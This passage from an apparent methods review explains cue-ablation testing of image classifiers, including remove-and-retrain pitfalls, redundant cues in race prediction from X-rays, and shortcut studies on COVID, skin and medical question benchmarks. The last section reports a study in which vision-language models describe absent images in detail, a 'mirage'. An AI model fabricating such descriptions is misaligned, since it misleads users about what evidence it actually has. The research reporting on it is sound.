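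An experiment with artificial data shows how much a retrained model can differ from the original. Hooker and colleagues created data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and removed the other 12 first. The original model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until the informative features were removed. The researchers consider the original model's early drop misleading. But their data also contained random noise that was shared across the features and roughly ten times as strong as the signal. A model could use the 12 uninformative features to estimate this noise and subtract it from the other four. The original model probably did depend on those 12 features, and retraining hid this because the new models learned to predict the label without them.

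Retraining can also introduce a new shortcut. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes *class information leakage*, in which a retrained model predicts the class from the pattern of removed pixels. For example, if a tester blacks out every bird along its outline, the black area keeps the bird's shape, and a retrained model can learn to tell a cardinal from a duck by the outline of the crest or bill.

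### Controls that leave the model unchanged

To test a particular model, a tester can compare the ablation with an equally large change that leaves the cue intact. Suppose covering the metal token on X-rays lowers accuracy by 12 points, and covering an equally large, medically irrelevant area lowers it by 10. Most of the 12-point drop probably comes from covering part of the image, and only about 2 points from losing the token.

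*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) made this kind of comparison by adding noise of the same strength to either the object or the background. Its score, *relative foreground sensitivity*, divides the difference between the two accuracies by the largest difference possible for their average:

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

where a_fg is accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg is accuracy with noise on the background, and ā is their average. If the two accuracies are 0.50 and 0.80, the average is 0.65. The largest difference with that average is 0.70 (between 0.30 and 1.00), so the score is 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43. A positive score means that noise on the object does more harm. Ships and birds had low scores across the models, and noise on their backgrounds often did more harm than noise on the objects themselves. However, the noise had equal strength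 at each pixel, not equal area. If a bird fills a fifth of the picture, background noise alters four times as many pixels, which could explain part of this result.

An equal-sized control is harder to design for colour or texture. A tester could compare grayscale with a brightness change that alters the pixel values by the same average amount but keeps the hues the same. However, two changes of the same numerical size may not make an image equally unlike the training images, so this control is weaker than covering two equal areas.

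Removing the cue at several strengths gives further evidence. If the model relies on the cue, accuracy should fall as the measured amount of the cue falls. If accuracy drops sharply when little of the cue has been removed, side effects of the edit are a more likely cause. The same is true if accuracy drops just as fast when the tester removes irrelevant regions, as it did for the ResNet-50 tested with black patches.

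Looking at which wrong answers the model gives also helps. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found that the CNN ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every image with strong noise. They measured this tendency with the entropy of the answers, which is highest, at 4 bits, when a model chooses all 16 categories equally often. The entropy of the networks' answers fell as the distortions grew stronger, while people continued to use all the categories about equally.

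If a model mistakes cardinals for other crested birds in a grayscale test, it is probably still using the shape of the head, so the loss of colour is a plausible reason for the error. If it labels cardinals, gulls and owls all as "bottle", the conversion has probably disrupted the model more generally. Looking at which wrong classes the model chooses is less useful when there are only two or three. A medical model that answers "healthy" too often might have lost real evidence of disease or might be reacting to black patches, and its answer would be the same in both cases.

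Replacing a removed cue with something realistic can make the altered images less unfamiliar to the model. *Inpainting* software fills a removed area with plausible content, such as more grass where a sign stood. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) recommend inpainting and blurring for removing information, because a patch of any fixed colour can carry information of its own. Even average gray would be a poor choice for a model whose task is to find gray boxes. They warn that the choice of inpainting program also affects the result. A program might fill the space behind a duck with another lake, putting back the cue the tester wanted to remove. The tester should therefore inspect the new images and inpaint an irrelevant area as a control. To remove a colour cue realistically, the tester could recolour a male cardinal buff brown, like a female, so that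 the image still shows a bird that could exist.

Testing the same cue with a second transformation can help rule out side effects, if the second transformation has different ones. Burgert and colleagues used two transformations for each cue, and they acknowledge that block borders and smoothing may affect a model independently of the cue. Grayscale and channel shuffling make a good pair because grayscale removes colour, while channel shuffling keeps the image colourful. Patch shuffling and patch rotation are a weaker pair because both create borders along the same grid, and those borders could explain why both lower accuracy. Grid distortion would pair better with either because it creates no borders.

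Testers who can train their own models can also estimate how much unfamiliarity alone lowers performance by training a second model on images where the cue is uninformative. Park and colleagues' classifier trained with random textures served this purpose. If such a model performs worse when texture is removed, the drop is unlikely to come from losing a useful cue.

### When training hides the effect

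The opposite error is to conclude that a model does not use a cue because its accuracy stays high without it. Most modern training recipes include *data augmentation*, which randomly alters the training images. Colour jitter changes their hue, saturation and brightness, while other methods blur them or mask parts of them. After such training, the ablated test images may be quite familiar to the model.

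Suppose a bird classifier trains on colour photographs and gray copies of them. It might learn to identify cardinals by their red plumage when the picture has colour and by their crest when it does not. A grayscale test would then show no drop in accuracy, but the classifier could still reject a brown female cardinal in a colour photograph. The test would show that the model can recognise cardinals without colour, but not that it ignores colour when it is available. Testing the model on photographs with misleading colour would expose the problem.

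Burgert and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results. The ResNet-50 with modern training coped much better with shuffled patches than the one with basic training, but some augmentation methods resemble that test. Cutout, for instance, masks a square of each training image. Modern training may have changed which cues the network uses in ordinary photographs, or may only have made the network better at handling broken-up images.

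Training data can have the same effect even without deliberate augmentation. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined why CLIP does so well on sketches, paintings and other pictures with simplified textures. They estimated that such pictures made up about 14% of a web collection of 200 million images, compared with about 1% of ImageNet. They then trained one CLIP model on 57 million photographs with fine texture, a second on a random sample of the same size from the whole collection, and a third on the first model's photographs with 13 million of them replaced by pictures with simplified textures.

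| Training images (57 million in each set) | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on sketches, paintings and similar pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random web sample | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced | 39.0 | 40.8 |

The three models differed little on photographs, but the one trained only on photographs scored less than half as high as the others on pictures with simplified textures. Comparing CLIP with an ImageNet-trained CNN on sketches therefore partly measures how many sketches each had in its training data. The higher scores could also reflect a change in the cues the models use, since training on sketches may make a model rely more on shape. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

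The benefit of training on a transformation can be very narrow, so testing a model on one unlike those in its training can reveal how much familiarity matters. In Geirhos and colleagues' noise experiments, networks trained on one type of distortion did better than people on that type. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than guessing on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look similar to people. If a model keeps its accuracy in grayscale but loses it when the colour channels are shuffled, the tester should check whether its training included gray images before concluding that the model does not use colour.

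The best check is to train the same network with and without the augmentation and compare the two. Bhatta and colleagues did something similar when they removed the gray pictures from their face collections before training. Outside testers cannot make this comparison for commercial models whose developers do not disclose the training data, so a small drop is weaker evidence that the model does not use the cue.

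## What a drop in accuracy does and does not show

Even a well-controlled cue ablation is easy to over-interpret. A drop in accuracy doesn't show that relying on the cue was a fault, because the cue may have been good evidence. A model may also use a cue heavily and lose no accuracy when the cue is removed, because other cues can lead it to the same answer.

### When accuracy stays level

A toy classifier with only two cues shows how the first mistake happens. It sorts birds into cardinals and blue jays by the score

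score = 3c + 2s

where c stands for colour and s for the shape of the bill. Each is +1 if the cue points to a cardinal, −1 if it points to a blue jay, and 0 if a tester has removed it. The classifier answers "cardinal" when the score is positive and "blue jay" when it is negative.

| Image | c | s | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | 1 | 1 | 5 | Cardinal |
| Cardinal, colour removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | Cardinal |
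| Cardinal, shape removed | 1 | 0 | 3 | Cardinal |
| Cardinal, both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | A guess |
| Cardinal's shape, blue jay's colour | −1 | 1 | −1 | Blue jay |

Blue jays get the same scores with the signs reversed. The classifier still gets every answer right when only colour or only shape is removed. A tester who ran both ablations and looked only at accuracy might conclude that the classifier needs neither cue, although these are the only cues it has. When the two cues disagree, the classifier always follows colour.

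The two cues are *redundant*, meaning that the classifier can still answer correctly when either one is missing. The drop in accuracy from removing a cue therefore depends on the test images as well as on the model. Suppose leaves hide the bill in half of the photographs. The classifier still labels every photograph correctly in colour, but in grayscale it has to guess whenever the bill is hidden, so its accuracy falls to 75% even though its weights are still 3 and 2.

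Recording the score would reveal the reliance on colour, because removing colour lowers the score from 5 to 2. Removing several cues at once also helps. Burgert and colleagues did this with ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet and then on other everyday photographs. The networks kept the most accuracy with only shape left, less with only texture, and almost none with only colour, so shape could partly make up for the loss of the other two cues. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because three cues give eight versions of each image and ten give 1,024. A tester can start with the pairs of cues most likely to substitute for each other.

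### Predicting race from X-rays

When an image contains redundant cues, even a long series of ablations can fail to show which ones a network uses. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists generally believe to be almost impossible. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random patient from a group than to a random patient outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On MIMIC-CXR, a collection of about 229,000 chest X-rays, a ResNet-34 reached about 0.98 for Black, White and Asian patients. Networks trained on one of three chest X-ray collections scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on the other two.

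The researchers then tried to find the cue responsible. They tested bone density, which is higher on average in Black patients, by reducing every pixel brighter than 60% of the maximum to that level. This evened out the brightness of the bones. A DenseNet-121, another CNN, had an AUC of 0.94 for Black patients with the original images and 0.96 when trained and tested on the altered ones. The researchers could not check whether some bone was still visible.

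The preprint *Reading Race* (2021) also describes a search for a telltale region, such as a corner with a hospital's marker. The researchers divided each image into a 3-by-3 grid, blacked out one square and trained a new network on the result. The AUC for White patients was 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square was missing. Networks trained on a single enlarged square scored 0.87 or 0.88 with any square from the top row, 0.81 or 0.82 with one from the middle row, and between 0.60 and 0.75 with one from the bottom row.

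Filtering by frequency gave a similar result. The researchers used the Fourier transform to arrange each image's frequencies on a map with the lowest at the centre, then erased part of the map and converted the rest back into an image. With a low-pass filter, which keeps only a central circle, performance became much worse only when the circle's diameter shrank to about 10. With a high-pass filter, which erases the circle, performance stayed high up to a diameter of 100, even though the radiologists on the team could not tell by then that the image was an X-ray.

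The preprint's results for separate frequency bands show the redundancy especially clearly. Each band in the table is a ring between two diameters on the frequency map, and the researchers trained a network on the filtered images for each entry. The AUCs are for White patients, for whom a DenseNet-121 scored about 0.93 on unfiltered images.

| Band (diameters on the frequency map) | AUC with only this band | AUC with this band removed |
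|---|---|---|
| 10 to 25 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 25 to 50 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 50 to 75 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 75 to 100 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 100 to 125 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 125 to 150 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 10 to 150 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Any one of the six narrow bands is enough on its own for a fairly good prediction, and removing any one of them barely reduces performance. Removing all six reduces it more, but the remaining frequencies still give an AUC of 0.82.

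Gichoya and colleagues also checked how well other patient data predicted race without the image. Body-mass index gave an AUC of 0.55 and disease labels gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body size together gave about 0.65. They concluded that the networks were not relying on these features alone, but they could not isolate any image feature that explained the result.

Many modest cues can add up to a very accurate prediction, so a model's accuracy can be explained even if no single cue is essential. Suppose nine independent cues each give an AUC of 0.75, with bell-shaped scores of equal spread in both groups. The best combination of all nine gives an AUC of 0.98. Removing any one lowers it only to 0.97, so each of the nine ablations would make the removed cue look unimportant. Real image regions and frequency bands are not independent, but the same reasoning applies to them in a weaker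 form.

Most of these results come from retrained networks, so they do not show which cues the original network used. The researchers tested the original network on a few of the changes, and its performance fell much more. Its AUC was between 0.74 and 0.80 with added noise and between 0.64 and 0.72 with blur, even though networks retrained on low-pass images had tolerated considerable loss of detail. The original network may have relied on fine detail that retrained networks did not need, or the unfamiliar look of the images may have caused some of the drop.

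### What later studies found about race

Later studies found some of the cues. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) links race prediction to how hospitals take and process the images. *RadDiff* (2026), which used AI to describe differences between sets of X-rays, likewise attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors. Gichoya and colleagues had argued against local imaging practice as the explanation, because their networks also worked at other hospitals. That rules out a quirk of one hospital, but the networks could still have picked up on practices that many hospitals share, such as using portable machines for patients too ill to stand.

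The results also differ between types of scan. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, including at other institutions. They predicted race less accurately, and those predictions generalized poorly to other institutions. The researchers suggest that the networks predicted known correlates of race in the patient population rather than race itself.

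None of this shows that a network trained to diagnose disease uses race to do so. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different groups, but their experiments did not test this. The preprint's closest evidence was a probe on a disease-detection network, which recovered race with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.86. As with the bird classifier, this shows that the network encoded race, but not that its answers depended on it.

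Sutariya and Petersen (2026) make the same distinction in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*. They cite Glocker and colleagues, who found that networks trained to detect a single disease encoded race about as strongly as a network trained only on ImageNet. The ImageNet network had never learned to diagnose anything, so finding race encoded in a network doesn't by itself show that the network uses race in diagnosis.

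Sutariya and Petersen trained disease classifiers on chest X-rays prepared in different ways and tested them on images from another hospital. Cropping the images to a box around the lungs lowered the probe's AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.593, while the AUC for diagnosis hardly changed (0.742 against 0.738). Blacking out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them lowered the race AUC further, to 0.566, and the diagnostic AUC to 0.696. Both methods remove the image edges, so the larger loss from blacking out could come from the extra tissue it hides or from the abrupt black borders it creates.

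The diagnostic score stayed level after cropping, but it also comes from retrained networks, so it does not show that a network trained on whole images makes no use of the outer part. Reducing the encoding of race did not reliably make the diagnoses more equal. Cropping reduced the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups from 0.078 to 0.068 on images from the other hospital, but slightly increased it, from 0.033 to 0.035, on images from the training hospital.

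In a 2024 *Nature Medicine* study, Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and colleagues found that the models best at predicting demographic information were also the least accurate at diagnosis for some groups, according to Inside Precision Medicine. One would expect this pattern if the models used demographic shortcuts, but it is a correlation between models, which may also differ in other ways.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) shows how much the choice of metric matters. It examined 117 chest X-ray models on MIMIC-CXR and found no significant racial difference in diagnostic AUC for any of them. However, 107 of the models had significant racial differences in false-positive rate, the share of patients without a condition who are classified as having it. AUC depends only on the order of the scores within each group. If every score in one group is a little higher, that group's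 AUC stays the same, but more of its healthy patients exceed a shared cutoff. The AUC result also doesn't rule out real differences, because a typical model needed a racial gap of about 0.066, averaged over the study's two hospitals, to count as significant.

### When accuracy falls

If accuracy still drops after controlling for the unfamiliarity of the altered images, the model relied on the removed cue for at least some of the test images. The drop does not show whether the model should have relied on that cue, which may be incidental in one field but central to another, as Burgert and colleagues' comparison of three fields illustrates.

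They trained separate ResNet-50s on fifteen datasets, five from each field, using only random crops and horizontal flips as augmentation. They then removed shape by shuffling patches, texture with the bilateral filter and colour with grayscale conversion, each at a range of strengths. Because the datasets have different numbers of classes, they corrected relative accuracy for guessing.

| Field | Datasets | Shape removed | Texture removed | Colour removed |
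|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | ImageNet, Caltech101, Flowers102, Oxford-IIIT Pet, STL10 | Largest drop of the three fields | Very small drop | Small drop |
| Medical images | PathMNIST (tissue slides), BloodMNIST (blood cells), DermaMNIST (skin lesions), RetinaMNIST (retinas), ChestMNIST (chest X-rays) | Smaller drop than for photographs | Moderate drop for tissue and blood, little for skin and retinas | Large drop for most datasets, none for the X-rays |
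| Satellite and aerial images | UCMerced, RSD46-WHU, DeepGlobe, PatternNet, AID | Smaller drop than for photographs | Large drop for all five datasets | Clear drop |

Burgert and colleagues attribute the differences to what defines the classes. A field or a residential area seen from above is a repeating pattern with no characteristic outline, so texture helps a network classify land. An animal or a vehicle in an ordinary photograph usually has a characteristic shape.

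The medical datasets vary a lot around their average. Chest X-rays are already gray, so converting ChestMNIST to grayscale could not lower its score, and including it in the average understates how much networks trained on coloured medical images depend on colour. For RetinaMNIST, each percentage point of accuracy lost lowers the corrected score by nearly three points, because the network was right on only 57.5% of validation images and guessing among the five classes would give 20%. The same loss lowers the PathMNIST score by just over one point, because its network was right 99.8% of the time.

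In the main comparison, most of the networks for everyday photographs had first trained on ImageNet, while those for the other two fields started from scratch. Burgert and colleagues therefore tested the missing combinations. The networks for everyday photographs depended more on colour and texture when they were trained without ImageNet. Satellite networks that had first trained on ImageNet lost up to 20% less performance when texture or colour was removed, and up to 7% more when shape was removed. The broad differences between fields remained, but part of the gap in the main comparison came from the networks' earlier training.

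### From reliance to shortcut

A large drop in accuracy on grayscale images can mean that a model was using good evidence, as with stained tissue slides. Most tissue is nearly transparent under a microscope, so laboratories stain it, most commonly with haematoxylin and eosin. Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin turns the surrounding material and connective tissue pink. A pathologist can therefore use colour to identify the kind of material present. A network that finds crowded, dark purple nuclei in a tumour is using evidence that the stain was meant to provide, so removing the colour should make its task harder.

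The exact shade of a stained slide depends partly on the laboratory, the batch of dye and the scanner. If most of the tumour slides in a training collection come from a cancer centre that stains its slides darker than other hospitals do, a network could learn to associate dark slides with cancer. Its accuracy might fall by 20 points in grayscale, and so might that of a network that used colour to find the nuclei.

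Cue ablation can only provide evidence that a model relies on a cue. To call that cue a shortcut, a tester must also show that its link with the label is accidental or unstable for the task, and that the model makes more errors where the link no longer holds.

Evidence about the link comes from the data and from people who know the subject. In the tissue example, the tester could count how many tumour and healthy slides came from each hospital, compare the slides' average colours, and ask a pathologist which differences matter for diagnosis. If nearly all the dark slides came from the cancer centre, and healthy slides from that centre were equally dark, the overall shade would be a poor guide to disease.

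Evidence of a shortcut has to come from errors on realistic images that break the link between stain shade and diagnosis, such as dark healthy slides from the cancer centre and pale tumour slides from elsewhere. If the network calls the dark healthy slides cancerous and misses the pale tumours, it has probably learned the shortcut. Slides from different hospitals also differ in sharpness and in the patients they come from, so the tester should also digitally recolour one set to match the other laboratory's shade. If recolouring alone changes the diagnoses, the shade is responsible.

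Whether a cue is a shortcut can also depend on where and when the model is used. Green is a reasonable sign of farmland in satellite pictures taken in early summer, but a model that depends on it may fail on pictures taken after the harvest.

### Checking the test on a planted shortcut

With natural images, nobody knows in advance how strongly a model relies on a cue, so it's hard to tell whether an ablation score is right. Park and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by controlling how often each texture matched its class. If the ablation works, accuracy should fall further when the texture predicted the label better in training.

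The drop below is accuracy on the matched test set minus accuracy with the texture removed, calculated from the CIFAR-10 averages. The other columns give the share of answers that followed the texture when it conflicted with the object, and when heavy blurring and fading left little of the object visible. In the "degraded" condition, the researchers lowered the quality of the training images but left the texture perfectly matched to the class.

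| Probability p that texture matches class | Drop when texture is removed | Followed texture in conflict | Followed texture with object mostly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.08 | 0.049 | 0.107 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.099 | 0.239 |
| 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.183 | 0.358 |
| 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.293 | 0.480 |
| 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.855 | 0.837 |
| 1.00, degraded | 0.71 | 0.773 | 0.981 |

The ablation passes this check. In the five undegraded conditions, the drop and both other measures rise with p. Park and colleagues also varied the overlay's strength from 15% to 50% for three values of p, and the classifiers trained with more informative textures always followed the texture more often when the cues conflicted.

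In the first row, removing an uninformative texture raised accuracy by 8 points because it uncovered the object, so zero is the wrong reference point. The 6-point drop at p = 0.25 is therefore 14 points worse than the result for an uninformative texture. Somewhere between these two conditions, the gain from uncovering the object would cancel the loss from removing a useful cue, and a tester would find no drop even though the classifier used the texture.

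The conflict results confirm that the classifier at p = 0.25 was already using the texture. If the texture had no influence, wrong answers would fall on the texture's class about as often as on any of the other eight wrong classes, or at a rate of about 0.05 in both of the first two rows. The actual rate is 0.049 at p = 0.10 but 0.099 at p = 0.25, roughly twice the expected rate.

A drop can also grow because the starting score is higher, which explains most of the increase between p = 0.10 and p = 0.75. The classifier at p = 0.75 relied on the texture but could still recognise most of the objects without it, while the one at p = 1.00 recognised only about a third. For deciding whether to use a model on images without the cue, its accuracy on those images is more useful than the drop, which also depends on how much the cue helped before.

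This is a favourable case for cue ablation. The texture of real fur would be harder to remove cleanly because it is part of the animal. The table shows only how a classifier trained on fixed representations learns to use a cue, not how the pretrained networks came to rely on particular cues.

### Weakening a cue does not stop a model learning it

The degraded condition had the largest drop. Accuracy with the texture removed was 0.129, hardly better than guessing among ten classes. Lowering image quality does not stop a classifier from using a surface texture if enough of the texture remains to tell the classes apart. The texture matched the class every time, while the lower quality could also obscure the object.

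Accuracy on the matched test sets would not have revealed that one of two classifiers failed when texture and object conflicted. Both used features from the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The classifier trained on clear images with p = 0.50 scored 0.894 on its matched set and 0.725 on the conflicting images. The one trained on degraded images with p = 1.00 scored 0.891 on its matched set and 0.037 on the conflicting images.

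Making the texture a poor guide to the label during training reduced the reliance on it, but the reduction did not last. Park and colleagues also trained whole networks, first on images whose textures matched the label at different rates, then on images with a highly predictive texture. Networks that started with p = 0.10 followed the texture in 6.8% of conflicts before the switch and in 82.7% after a single pass through the new data. After 48 passes, every network followed it every time. An ablation result therefore applies only to the version of the model tested, and anyone who trains the model further should repeat the test.

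The finding also matters for ablations that only weaken a cue. Even at an overlay strength of 15%, classifiers trained with a perfectly matched texture followed it in 60% of conflicts. If a filter leaves a faint trace of a cue and accuracy doesn't fall, the classifier may still be relying on that trace.

### What a tester can conclude

The table assumes that the tester has measured the model's scores as well as its accuracy, and has checked that the removal worked.

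| Result | Permitted conclusion | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and scores both stay level | The model shows no measurable reliance on the cue in these images | Test harder images and images with a misleading cue, and check whether training included similar alterations |
| Accuracy stays level but scores fall | The model may rely on the cue while others cover for it | Compare with an equally large irrelevant change, then remove the likely substitutes together |
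| Accuracy stays level after retraining without the cue | The remaining image contains enough information for the task | Test the original model, since it may still use the cue |
| Accuracy rises | The cue was misleading, or it hid better evidence | Compare with a model trained where the cue is uninformative |
| Accuracy falls, but no more than after an equally large irrelevant change | The test has not shown reliance on the cue | Remove the cue by a method with different side effects |
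| Accuracy falls clearly more than after the irrelevant change | The model relies on the cue in some of these images | Find out how the cue came to go with the label, and whether it is valid evidence for the task |
| The model relies on the cue, and its link with the label is valid and holds in new settings | The reliance is justified for those settings | Repeat the test if the setting changes or the model has further training |
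| The model relies on the cue, the link is accidental or unstable, and errors rise where it breaks | The cue is a shortcut for this task | Break the link in the training data, retrain and test again |

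## The reverse test: removing the evidence the model ought to use

The tests described so far remove a suspected shortcut and look for a drop in accuracy. A tester can also remove the evidence the model ought to use and see whether it still does well. If the birds are painted out of a set of photographs and a classifier can still tell which ones showed cardinals and which showed blue jays, it must be using something else, such as a feeder or snow on the branches.

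The objection about unfamiliar images is much weaker here, because a black hole in the middle of a photograph could easily explain a failure but not a success. If nothing left in the picture correlates with the species, the model's answers can't either, however it reacts to the hole. With equal numbers of both birds, its expected accuracy is then 50%, and on 400 photographs it would score between about 45% and 55% in 95% of tests. A score of 70% therefore means that the altered images still contain information about the species. Unfamiliarity probably lowers the score, so the remaining cue may be stronger than it looks. The main exception is an alteration that itself differs between the species, such as a larger hole for the larger bird.

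If a classifier trained on ordinary photographs can still identify the species after the birds are removed, it can use the background. If the tester retrained it on birdless photographs, its success shows only that the backgrounds in this collection predict the species.

### Chest X-rays without lungs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with accuracies above 90%. Most studies took all their COVID-19 images from one public collection and their other images from elsewhere, so a network could have scored well just by recognising which collection an image came from.

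Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested whether a model could identify which collection an X-ray came from with most of the lungs hidden. They resized X-rays from four collections so that the shorter side was 360 pixels, covered the centre with a black square 300 pixels wide, and retrained AlexNet to identify the collection. It separated the COVID-19 collection from the other three with AUCs of 0.93 to 0.99. To check whether this depended on the scans' proportions or contrast, they cropped the images to similar proportions, evened out the contrast and used a smaller square. The lowest AUC was still 0.92.

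The researchers trained AlexNet on images with the lungs blacked out, so the result shows that a network could have done well on such a mixture of images without seeing the lungs. It doesn't show that any published COVID-19 detector worked this way.

Maguolo and Nanni also looked for a fairer test. They trained AlexNet to separate COVID-19 images from two of the other collections, then tested it on new COVID-19 images and the third collection. With the lungs hidden, a fair test should give an AUC near 0.5. They got 0.68 and 0.62 when they held out two of the collections in turn, and 0.36 when they held out the other, which contained X-rays of children. A score that far below 0.5 is also evidence of a cue. The network rated the children's scans as more likely to show COVID-19 than the COVID-19 scans, probably because they looked even less like the non-COVID images in its training set.

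In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) tested both retrained networks and networks trained on whole images, using five conditions and 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest collection. Networks trained and tested on images with a black rectangle over the lungs reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.72 and 0.60, so those facts alone do not explain the networks' success.

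For all five conditions, networks trained on whole images did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs. They may have done poorly on isolated lungs because lungs on a black background looked so strange. The network's representations of those images had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 to those of the whole images, compared with 0.90 for images without lungs. Unfamiliarity does not explain the networks' success without lungs, which shows that they could use something outside the lungs.

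Some of the evidence the networks used may have been legitimate. The heart stays visible when a mask follows the outline of the lungs, and an enlarged heart was one of the five conditions. Fluid can also show at the edge of the mask. To check how much a doctor could still see, Sourget and colleagues gave the altered images to a radiology resident, who found only 2 of the 35 conditions present in images without lungs, one of them an enlarged heart. The study was small, with one reader and 35 cases, but the gap between the resident and the networks was large.

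### Skin photographs without the lesion

In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues removed the evidence for melanoma, a skin cancer, in three stages. They first blacked out the lesion but left its outline. An irregular border is a warning sign, so they then covered the outline with a rectangle. Finally, because melanomas tend to be larger than harmless moles, they made every rectangle at least 250 by 250 pixels in an image of 299 by 299. This covered about 70% of the image and hid most differences in size. At each stage they trained and tested new networks on the altered images.

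Performance fell as Bissoto and colleagues removed more information, but even at the last stage the AUC was above 0.67, the score of 157 German dermatologists on a published benchmark. When they made every image completely black as a control, the AUC was 0.50, which confirms that their procedure doesn't produce good scores from images that contain no information.

The dermatologists judged different pictures, so the comparison with them is less striking than it sounds. One of the two collections, an educational atlas, seems to contain many textbook cases, since a standard checklist that doctors use reaches an AUC of 0.917 on it. The important comparison is with chance, an AUC of 0.50. The networks also beat chance when trained on one collection and tested on the other, so the cue was not specific to either one. Bissoto and colleagues suspected artefacts such as ruler marks, ink, gel bubbles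 and dark corners, but did not identify which ones mattered.

Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, objected to the rectangular masks because a lesion's shape is important in diagnosis, and used masks that preserve it. A dermatologist would use that shape, so a good score with these masks is less surprising and is weaker evidence of shortcuts.

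### Recognising objects from small patches

A researcher can also build the removal into the network. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced the BagNets, which appeared earlier as a check on stylised images. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3-by-3 filters replaced by 1-by-1 filters, which limits it to small patches of the image. It gives each patch a score for every class, then averages the scores over the image. Because it ignores where the patches are, five separate wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of a bicycle would.

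With 17-pixel patches, the network's top five predictions included the right class for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, about the same as AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, they did so for 87.6%. People normally identify objects by their overall shape, but a model can evidently do well on ImageNet without that information.

Some of the informative patches were not part of the object. BagNets recognised the tench, a large fish, partly by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Other patches contained a flamingo's beak or the text on a book jacket. A 33-pixel patch has room for local shape as well as texture, so high accuracy from small patches does not come from texture alone.

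BagNets were trained under this restriction, so their accuracy shows how well ImageNet photographs can be classified under it, not how ordinary networks classify them. To test an ordinary network, Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs into texture-like images that kept their local patterns but lost the objects' overall shape. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the images very hard to recognise. But the scrambling program preserved statistics of VGG's own internal features, which favoured VGG, and it doesn't work properly for newer designs such as ResNet.

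### Questions without pictures

A tester can withhold the whole image from a vision-language model. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Readiness* with multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Each question combined a short case description with one or more images.

| Model | NEJM, with image (%) | NEJM, no image (%) | JAMA, with image (%) | JAMA, no image (%) |
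|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2 | 25.3 | 38.2 | 32.6 |

A patient's symptoms are valid evidence, so a model can score well without the image and not be using a shortcut. Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered from the text, many of which just asked for the diagnosis. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the image and 37.7% without it, and guessing would give 20%. Without the image, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored about the same as GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually declined to answer, which is the better response to a missing image.

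Replacing all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions lowered GPT-5's score without the image to 20.0%, the guessing level, and raised its score with the image to 90.9%. The extra points without the image therefore came from a cue in the original set of options. The models may have memorised the published questions, or the wrong options may have hinted at the right one.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) found that GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average across six benchmarks when the images were removed. The models often described the missing picture in detail, which the researchers call a mirage. GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess, so testing only with that kind of prompt may underestimate how much the question's text reveals about the answer.

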